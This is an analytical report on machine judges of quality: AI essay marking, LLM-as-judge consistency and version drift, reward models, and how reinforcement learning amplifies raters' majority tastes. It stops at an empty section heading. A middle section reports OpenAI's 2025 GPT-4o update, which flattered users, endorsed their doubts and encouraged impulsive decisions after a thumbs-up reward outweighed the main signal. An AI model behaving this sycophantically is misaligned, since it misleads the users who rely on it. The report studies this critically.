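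No More Marking was sceptical at first. In January 2025 it reported that reversing the order of two stories changed 23% of an older model's decisions. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that the model now makes every decision twice to cancel out this effect. It also transcribes each script before judging it, so untidy handwriting has little effect on its decisions.

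The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%. At ten judgements per script, a class of 26 needs 260 judgements, of which the teacher makes 26. Each judgement involves two scripts, so the teacher sees every script twice. At one school, a head of department did the human share for a year group of 269 pupils in an hour and 12 minutes.

The table combines the trial that Schools Week covered with figures from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* and No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*:

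| Assessment | Scripts | Teachers' decisions | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 44 schools | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% |
| Later assessment, 177 schools | About 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% |
| One class | 26 | 26 | 62% |

The company puts typical agreement between teachers at 85% to 87%. For the large assessment, it counted an agreement whenever the script a teacher chose scored higher on the final scale, which came mostly from AI judgements. Averaging removes noise from that scale, and the teacher's own choice is part of it. The 83% therefore measures how often teachers' choices matched the scale, not how often a teacher and the AI agreed about the same pair. It is comparable with the human figure only if the company calculated both in the same way. Agreement also depends on how much the scripts differ, and the class of 26 had a narrow range of ability. In addition, 26 decisions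 are too few for a precise figure.

In *The black box of AI assessment*, Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, who help run the company, point out that the AI's scores rise with age along the curve found in earlier research, and that pupils who do well in one session tend to do well in the next. They also reviewed the largest disagreements and found that most came from teachers who had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting.

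This is good evidence against gross errors but weaker evidence about which qualities the AI rewards, because older children also write longer pieces with rarer words. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves say that an AI could measure only length and still be highly reproducible. A slight bias toward long sentences could also tip thousands of close decisions without causing any large disagreements.

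OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* found such preferences when it compared three AI systems with human markers on psychology exams at three British universities. The AI marks rose with length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary, which had almost no relation to the human marks. The systems marked adults' exam answers rather than comparing children's writing, so the result may not carry over. No More Marking could find out by running the same analysis on its own scripts.

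Schools can choose the criteria for assessments they set themselves, and the company expects to fix the AI's smaller errors by adjusting the prompt. It is harder for a pupil to challenge a mark. In Texas a new reader can check a score against the rubric, but *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, warns that comparative decisions are hard to appeal because it is often hard to work out what they were based on. For public qualifications, where the stakes are higher, Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that the regulator's rules don't allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark.

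### Reliable judges with doubtful validity

In the OpRaise study, the AI systems were far more consistent than accurate. When they re-marked 100 essays over five days, two of the three gave the same mark at least 98% of the time, and the systems also agreed well with each other. Yet their combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for only 63% of submissions at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. They gave middling marks to both the best and the worst work. Human markers often disagree too, and at Cambridge the AI agreed with them about as well as another person could be expected to. The other two universities could not have relied on the Cambridge result.

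In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments and found two that gave highly repeatable verdicts but were biased by the position in which an answer appeared. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position in about 69% of verdicts, even though each answer appeared equally often in both. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order would not reveal this bias.

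Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement overstates how well judges perform. On MT-Bench, a popular set of human preferences, it was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Chance explains only part of that gap. With two equally common options, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, but the best judge had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Much of the rest is probably because the simple figure leaves out pairs that people had called a tie. The judges were therefore decent at picking the winner when people preferred one answer, but worse at recognising ties.

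Judges also contradict themselves on near-ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges tested, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Models were more consistent when they first wrote themselves a rubric. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so they are not a firm standard for comparison either.

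When grading uses a pass mark, the most serious difference between judges may be how harshly they score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' rankings matched human grading about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made the results more consistent but not more accurate.

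### Verdicts that change with the model version

A new version of a model can change the standard while the prompt stays the same. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave 20 models the official review form for ICLR, a large AI conference, and had them review papers submitted for 2027. The successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus recommended these shares of the main sample for acceptance:

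| Reviewer | Share rated for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

This sample had only 24 papers, but the share still fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn papers. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. OpenAI's models were strict throughout.

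Guo tried to set a written standard by telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then recommended 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 recommended 12%. A model that sees one paper at a time can't determine whether that paper is in the top 30%, so each version applied its own standard.

Much of the change came from the critiques. After Guo had them rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked these weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 was therefore finding more faults, most of them real, and a judge that gets better at finding faults becomes stricter unless someone raises the number an acceptable paper may have.

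The two Opus versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, so a conference could correct most of the shift by moving its threshold. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no threshold could have separated them.

All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted essay scores, by up to 133 points. A school that didn't know about the change could have mistaken such a shift for a sharp decline in its pupils' writing. A school can avoid this by staying on the old version, but only while the provider offers it, and one of Sunkavalli's 12 models became unavailable halfway through the study. A school can keep a copy of an open-weight model for as long as it likes.

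Otherwise the school has to check each new version against the old one. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Correcting a judge's severity took 30 to 100 essays with human scores, so a school that adopted a prompt to avoid collecting human scores still needs some. OpRaise warns that universities may find it hard to keep producing good human marks, or to return to human marking, once they have moved the staff and money elsewhere.

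## Reward models and the taste of trained AI systems

A machine judge that marks an essay leaves the essay unchanged, but a reward model's scores are used to train the AI system whose answers it marks, so that later answers score higher. A slight preference among the raters can therefore end up in almost everything the system writes.

### From choices to a trained model

Developers begin by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model, usually a language model modified to output one number per answer. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns choices between pictures into scores. If a share $p$ of raters choose answer A over answer B, the gap between the two scores that fits their choices is

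$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A to style B in answers that are otherwise equally good. The scores for the two styles then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At this stage the scores preserve the raters' split, because the formula turns a gap of 0.405 back into 60%.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the language model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Without a brake, the model could stray into odd text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then looks for the highest value of

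$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. (They define $\beta$ the other way up, so in their version a larger value means a weaker penalty.) For two styles, this comes to

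$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the starting model writes each style half the time, the odds of A after training are $e^{0.405/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model writes A 60% of the time and matches the raters. With $\beta$ = 0.1 they are about 58 to 1, and the model writes A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the model writes A for other majorities.

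| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.099 | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which is why a modest majority taste becomes nearly the only output. Even with the same reward and $\beta$, a model that began by writing A only 1% of the time would reach about 37%. Real training stops short of the exact solution and usually combines several rewards, so these percentages are only illustrative.

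The 98% rate is defensible. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer A, the rest always prefer B, and the model can't tell them apart. A model that writes A 60% of the time will give a user the preferred style 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). One that writes A 98% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. A model that has to guess should therefore choose what the majority prefers. But users who prefer B will then almost never get it unless they ask, and there may be many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default "can't capture every preference" and mentions 500 million weekly users, a 40% minority of whom would be 200 million people.

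### Whose opinions the scores match

OpenAI's account of its training lists what the company considers when it chooses reward signals, such as whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. It does not describe the people who supply the judgements. Some public collections do describe these people. PRISM, a set of about 27,000 conversations between people and language models, records the age, education, religion, region and other traits of those who gave feedback.

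When the raters are unknown, researchers can use a reward model's scores to examine whose opinions it reflects. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares totalling 100% to compare them with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people varied mostly by model. On the PRISM dataset, the best of the seven scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

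The models were largely similar in which groups they matched better and worse. On the survey questions, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, ranging from 0.05 for citizenship to 0.91 for income. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views were among the worst. Prompting the models for a particular group's preferences didn't remove their biases.

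A reward model that hardly distinguishes between the answers gives them nearly equal shares, and those shares will look most like the opinions of whichever group is most evenly divided. That could explain both why the models agree with each other and why they poorly match people who hold strong views. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that anybody trained these models on Southern opinion, though they do make it unlikely that the models represent all groups equally well.

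A reward model's overall stereotype score can hide two biases that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models. The leading models gave higher scores to sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but to sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. Of the five models examined in depth, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

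### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's taste comes from sources other than its raters. Developers normally build a reward model on a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Christian and colleagues asked whether the choice of this base model affects the reward model's values.

They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. This method is thorough but only works for very short answers. They repeated it for 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, and compared how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words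 like "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, or relationships with others, with words like "love" and "friends".

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized. Communion words were common in both families' ten top-scoring words, averaging five for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama, but Llama's top ten also had an average of 2.3 agency words, while Gemma's had none. In one pair of reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, the Gemma version's top answer was "Love" and the Llama version's was "Freedom".

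Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before they were turned into reward models. They then trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. In another developer's models, the gap was large even after more than 630,000 pairs, but the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

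The ten open models also differed on moral dimensions such as care and fairness, but the training experiments tracked only agency and communion and used small reward models. One-word answers are also unrepresentative of what chatbots write, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. The result still changes how to read the training formula. The penalty $\beta$ is supposed to balance the raters' preferences against the starting model's tendencies, but the reward model also has tendencies inherited from its own base model. Lowering $\beta$ therefore gives more weight to those tendencies as well as to the raters' preferences.

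### Uniform answers to open questions

If training amplifies majority tastes, language models should give similar answers even to questions that have many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such questions from real conversations with chatbots. They had more than 70 language models each answer 100 of these questions 50 times. They measured the similarity of pairs of answers by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's content, on a scale where 1 means identical.

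When one model answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both described a line of phone cases with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly called it a river, with a smaller cluster of answers around time as a weaver.

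*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. It points out that the only comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, whose similarity is about 0.11 because they share no subject. Answers to the same question that express different ideas already have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed the 0.8 threshold. Two answers can therefore pass it even when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

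Some of the effect remains. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. The river is also as dominant as it first seemed. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could check. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of those original answers, so the second cluster was a mistake. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% among answers that a reader could classify, but it didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

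Schaeffer and colleagues do not include a comparison with people, who have also described time as a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect answers from crowdworkers but left those answers out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Neither study shows that reward models cause the uniformity. In the worked example, a modest preference for rivers would produce this sort of uniformity, but a language model that has only learned to imitate human text might write about rivers nearly as often. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data, including text written by other models. A direct test would be to ask one model the same questions before and after reward training.

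### Judges where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested the judges. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and another 25 choose between the answers in each of 500 pairs, for 31,250 judgements in all. Most preference datasets have only a few judgements per item, so you can't tell from them whether a two-to-one split reflects a careless rater or a real difference in taste. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four LLM judges.

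The machine scores fitted the human averages less well where the raters disagreed most and where the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems assume a single consensus about quality. A reward model does so by construction, since it gives each answer one number, but the drop in fit is weaker evidence of this than it looks. An average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are widely spread, and there is little difference to predict among answers of nearly equal quality. Even a perfect judge of average taste would do worse on both groups, so the useful comparison is between the machine's fit and how well one rater's scores predict the average of the other 24.

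The practical risk is that training can turn small gaps in reward scores into strong preferences that no group of raters ever held. If two answers are equally popular but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, a model that starts out equally likely to give either will, after training with $\beta$ = 0.1, give the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

### Creative writing without mistakes to find

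Reward models reach accuracies of up to 95% on standard tests, but those tests include many answers that are factually wrong or unsafe. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the models on writing without such errors. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, including poems, film scripts and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed texts with serious errors in grammar or fact. Professional raters scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair went into the test only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart.

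| Type of judge | Number tested | Average agreement with raters | Best result in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Reward model that writes out its reasoning first | 3 | 65% | 81.8% |
| General language model with a prompt | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and that judging style requires written reasoning. The first conclusion has better support than the second. The 81.8% they report for reward models that write out their reasoning is the best single result in English, while the average for the three such models across both languages is about 65%. General language models with strong reasoning did no better than others. Two of the score-only reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7%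 reported for score-only models uncertain.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varied by genre, but some genres had very few pairs of texts. One model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is what two right answers out of 11 would give. The texts were also less closely matched for length than the design intended. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected texts, so many pairs must have differed considerably in length, and a judge could have used that as a clue.

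A judge can score near 50% and still have consistent taste. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the raters on 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Guessing would produce a result that far from 50% less than one time in a thousand. Unless the order of the texts influenced it, o3's preferences consistently differed from the raters'.

The raters' own standard is contestable too. After eight hours of training, four people rated the English texts and seven rated the Chinese ones. Their instructions reserved the top score for originality and flair and gave a well-made but predictable text a 2. A reader who likes a conventional detective story done properly would be marked wrong on many of these pairs. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a higher score would mean closer agreement with these 11 people.

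### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly use reward models that apply a written list of criteria. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce the criteria. A large language model reads a pair of answers and a label showing which is better. It analyses both answers, quotes supporting passages, and writes a short rubric that explains the difference. A smaller model learns from about 3,000 examples to write such rubrics, and another model uses the rubrics to choose between answers.

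The larger version averaged 88.3% on three standard tests, compared with 81.4% for the best of five score-only reward models. A developer can also read the rubric and object to it, which is impossible with a bare number. However, none of the three tests measures taste. The rubrics also have limited power to correct the labels, because the researchers discarded any rubric that led the judge to disagree with the existing label. If a rater who liked long answers had chosen the longer one, for example, they kept only rubrics that led the judge to choose it too.

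Liu and colleagues also took rubrics from an older method, deleted criteria at random and retrained the judge. Its accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the older rubrics were repetitive. It could also mean that the judge reaches much the same verdict whatever the rubric lists, as LLM judges sometimes do when given an institution's criteria. In that case, a developer would learn little from the rubric about the standard the judge applies.

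### The flattering update of GPT-4o

A change in rewards can quickly alter the standard. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI calls sycophancy.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

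An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the users' clicks favour the flattering one by 0.4. The total gap in favour of frankness is then 0.3 − 0.4$w$, where $w$ is the weight given to the clicks:

| Weight of the clicks | Gap in favour of frankness | Frank answers at $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 95% |
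| 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 1 | −0.1 | 27% |

The only difference between the second row and the third is that the developer has given the clicks more weight. The users' opinions and their clicks are the same in both.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Two days after the release was complete, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

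This was arguably an ordinary error, since a chatbot that encourages reckless decisions serves nobody. It was also a conflict between the standard users applied when they clicked and the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave that discourages sycophancy. Those users weren't voting on a policy, and probably few knew their clicks would affect everyone else's answers. OpenAI was entitled to overrule them, but the result depended on one company's decision about how much to trust its users.

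### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, organises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. The version OpenAI described in February 2025 had sections on a warm, empathetic default tone and on formatting.

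Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. But he regrets the removal of two sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious, and he objects to classing them as style. The objection has some force, because the line between taste and values is contested. For example, whether people consider a chatbot's warmth a matter of style depends on whether they find it insincere or think its absence harms lonely people.

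Where the Spec gives no guidance on style, including where a rule has been removed, the tone of an answer depends more on the other reward signals and on what the base model learned, neither of which the public can read. OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement where they have no instructions, but on a question like how warm an answer should be, that judgement is mostly the taste the model acquired in training.

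According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. For a while, the published standard will differ from the one the models apply, so anyone who uses the Spec to predict a model's answer may be wrong.

OpenAI keeps the right to revise its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Other companies now publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

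### Retraining on old preferences

A natural objection to worries about fixed tastes is that AI companies retrain their models so often that no reward model lasts long enough to fix a standard. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training, and withdrew one bad update within days. By contrast, a school district that dislikes its essay-scoring program may wait years for a new contract.

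A company can indeed change its reward model quickly, but whether the taste changes depends on the labels. If developers fit a new reward model to the same choices, in which 60% of the raters preferred A, the reward gap will still be 0.405, and a fifth round of training will push the trained model in the same direction as the first.

Reusing preference data is common in open research. Liu and colleagues trained their 2026 model on a collection that draws on several older sets of preferences and instructions, including UltraFeedback from 2023. The reward models that still differed after 630,000 pairs were trained on a mixture of existing public datasets. Researchers reuse tests too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so a small panel's view of good writing now helps to rank later judges. Companies may collect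 far more new data than academics can, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the GPT-4o update how much preference data it carries over from one version to the next.

Labels written by models are a greater problem because they can remove the minority altogether. Liu and colleagues had a large Qwen model write the preference labels for training their judge. Suppose a developer does this with a model that learned from the 60% majority and now prefers A 98% of the time. The next reward model will be fitted to labels that split 98 to 2, a gap of about 4.05 instead of 0.405. Even with $\beta$ = 1, the next system will write A 98% of the time, and its data will contain no sign that 40% of the original raters disagreed. If the labels come from a reward model and always favor the response with the higher score, the split is 100 to 0.

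This outcome isn't inevitable. A labelling model can follow a rubric that leaves out the two styles, or imitate several kinds of rater, and a developer can mix its labels with human ones. But new human labels are harder to get than they may seem. Schaeffer and colleagues gave up on their crowdworkers' metaphors because so many seemed machine-written, and people paid to compare answers could use a chatbot too. Fresh preferences from actual users can also cause problems. Users' thumbs-up clicks helped produce the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

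## How the cases compare on origin, drift and reversal

| Case | Who supplied the standard | When they fixed it | What has moved since | Who may change it | Can the person judged appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater on the GRE | ETS, through its rubric and trained readers | 2008 | ETS has added filters for nonsense essays | ETS | No need to: a human reader's score is the one that counts |
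| Texas state tests | The Texas Education Agency, with teachers who chose sample answers | 2023 | The engine, refitted each season; automatic rescoring near the line since December 2025 | The agency or the legislature | Yes, for $50 unless the score changes |
| Australian age ratings | Parliament, ministers and the Classification Board | Act of 1995, film guidelines of 2012 | Stricter rules on gambling in games since 2024 | Federal, state and territory ministers together | The publisher can |
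| Perspective API | Jigsaw and its crowdworkers | 2017 | The model, retrained without notice; the service ends on 31 December 2026 | Jigsaw | No, though websites could send corrections |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Contest voters, AI enthusiasts, volunteers and Christoph Schuhmann | 2022 | Nothing in the predictor itself | Anyone who trains a replacement | No |
| LLM judges | The writer of the prompt and the model's developer | With each new prompt | The model, with each new version | The institution (prompt) and the developer (model) | Depends on the institution |
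| Reward models | Raters, users, the company and the base model | With each training run | The rewards and, at OpenAI, the published Model Spec | The company | Nobody is judged, but users can ask for another style |

In Texas and Australia, a public authority adopted and published the standard. Some of the other standards came partly from people who did not know they were setting one. The photographers who voted in online contests before 2012, for example, could not have expected to influence image generators. Their accidental standard also spread further than the official ones. The Texas rubric applies only where the agency has authority, but anyone could download the LAION predictor.

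Formal appeals exist in the two cases where a machine's verdict has official force, but different people can use them. A Texas parent can pay for a new reading of a child's essay. In Australia, the Minister for Justice's *Classification (Approved Classification Tools) (Application for Revocation of Classification) Determination 2015* lets only ministers and the publisher apply to the Classification Board to revoke a tool's rating. They have two years to apply, instead of the three months the Act would otherwise allow. According to the explanatory statement, restricting who can apply keeps out vexatious applicants.

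During the consultation, someone suggested adding any "person aggrieved" by a rating. The government replied that such a person could already apply to the Classification Review Board, a separate body that reconsiders decisions on their merits. But Australian Classification's *Apply for a review of a classification decision* says that a person aggrieved must have a greater interest in the work than an ordinary member of the public. A parent who thinks a game's rating is too low will usually have to complain and hope that the Board acts on its own initiative.

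The Board can nevertheless overrule the tools more easily than it can overrule the people who set broadcasters' ratings. Broadcasters' own ratings also count as the Board's decisions, and there were 1,299 of them in 2024–25. But the Board has no power to revoke them, according to the annual report of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board.

### Five kinds of drift

The gap between a machine's standard and people's can change in five ways:

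- People's standard moves and the machine stays where it was, a risk in Australia, where successive reviews found that the rules behind the tools had fallen behind the public.
- The machine changes under an unchanged name, as Perspective did whenever Jigsaw retrained it.
- People adapt their work to the machine, as some Chinese coaching schools seem to have done by having GRE candidates memorise generic text.
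- Human judges become calibrated to the machine, which could happen in Australia because Board members check films that a tool has already rated.
- One machine's verdicts train the next, as when a large Qwen model wrote the preference labels for a new judge.

These seven cases offer little evidence that human judges adjust to a machine. Australian Board members revoked four out of five of the Netflix decisions they checked in 2018–19, which does not suggest deference. However, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites research on professional tennis in which the number and kinds of mistakes umpires made changed once an AI system was checking their calls. A tennis ball is either in or out, so an umpire who adjusts to an accurate machine may be getting better at the job, but an essay reader who adjusts to a scoring engine cannot be as sure of improving.

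### A model of the gap

Suppose the machine's standard is fixed and people close a share $a$ of their remaining distance to it in each round, such as a school year. If the gap starts at $g_0$, then after $t$ rounds it is

$$g_t = (1-a)^t g_0$$

At $a$ = 0.1, the gap halves in about 6.6 rounds. If teachers would at first give a plain essay a 5 and the machine gives it a 3, the teachers would give it about a 3.7 after ten rounds and a 3.2 after twenty. The 0.1 is invented, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

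A school that tracked only the agreement between its teachers and its machine would see steady improvement whether the teachers were adapting to the machine or programmers were refitting the machine to the teachers' scores. To tell which was happening, the school would have to keep some essays with their original scores and later have its current teachers and machine score them again. If the teachers' scores have changed and the machine's have not, the teachers have adapted to the machine.

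### Evidence that people adapt

People change their behaviour for a machine judge, but they may be wrong about what it scores highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports studies with 13,342 participants in all, mostly about job and college applications. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI to assess them agreed more strongly with statements about thinking analytically, averaging 6.00 on a seven-point scale against 5.59 for those who expected a person. They also agreed less with statements about relying on intuition.

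The participants believed, without being told, that an AI would give more weight to analysis than a person would. This may not be true of current systems. The participants were moving towards a standard they had guessed, which could take them further from the machine's actual standard.

Almog and colleagues paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. About half expected ChatGPT to grade them and the rest expected a graduate student. The criteria for both groups were that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted text.

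For their length, the ChatGPT group's captions were worse, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. This was true whether people or a language model graded them, so the writers had not discovered how to please the machine. The session lasted only about 75 minutes, however, and people who receive scores year after year have more chance to learn. (Cost gives institutions a strong reason to use machine judges anyway. Grading everything by AI cost $11.67 plus a day's programming, against $6,480 for three graduate students.)

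Other research concerns people who write with a language model's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made stories individually better but more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that styles converge even when writers use models from different companies.

These studies don't establish that the writers' own taste has changed, because texts also become more alike when a machine writes part of them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of authors' native languages in research papers have weakened since language models arrived. When a model rewrote the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than they had between the two periods. Direct use of the tools is therefore a plausible cause, but the paper does not test whether authors have also come to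 prefer a more uniform style.

Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers can't paste in generated text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. They compared the use of words that ChatGPT favours with a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release, but 15% less common than expected in the last six months of the data. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

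Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that people pick up a machine's vocabulary, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about standards, because someone can say "mug" without thinking it the better word. The fall of "delve" suggests that $a$ is not constant. It came as a new language model was released and as more people recognised the word as a sign of machine writing, so some speakers may have been deliberately avoiding it, which would make $a$ negative.

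### Retraining on what the machine has influenced

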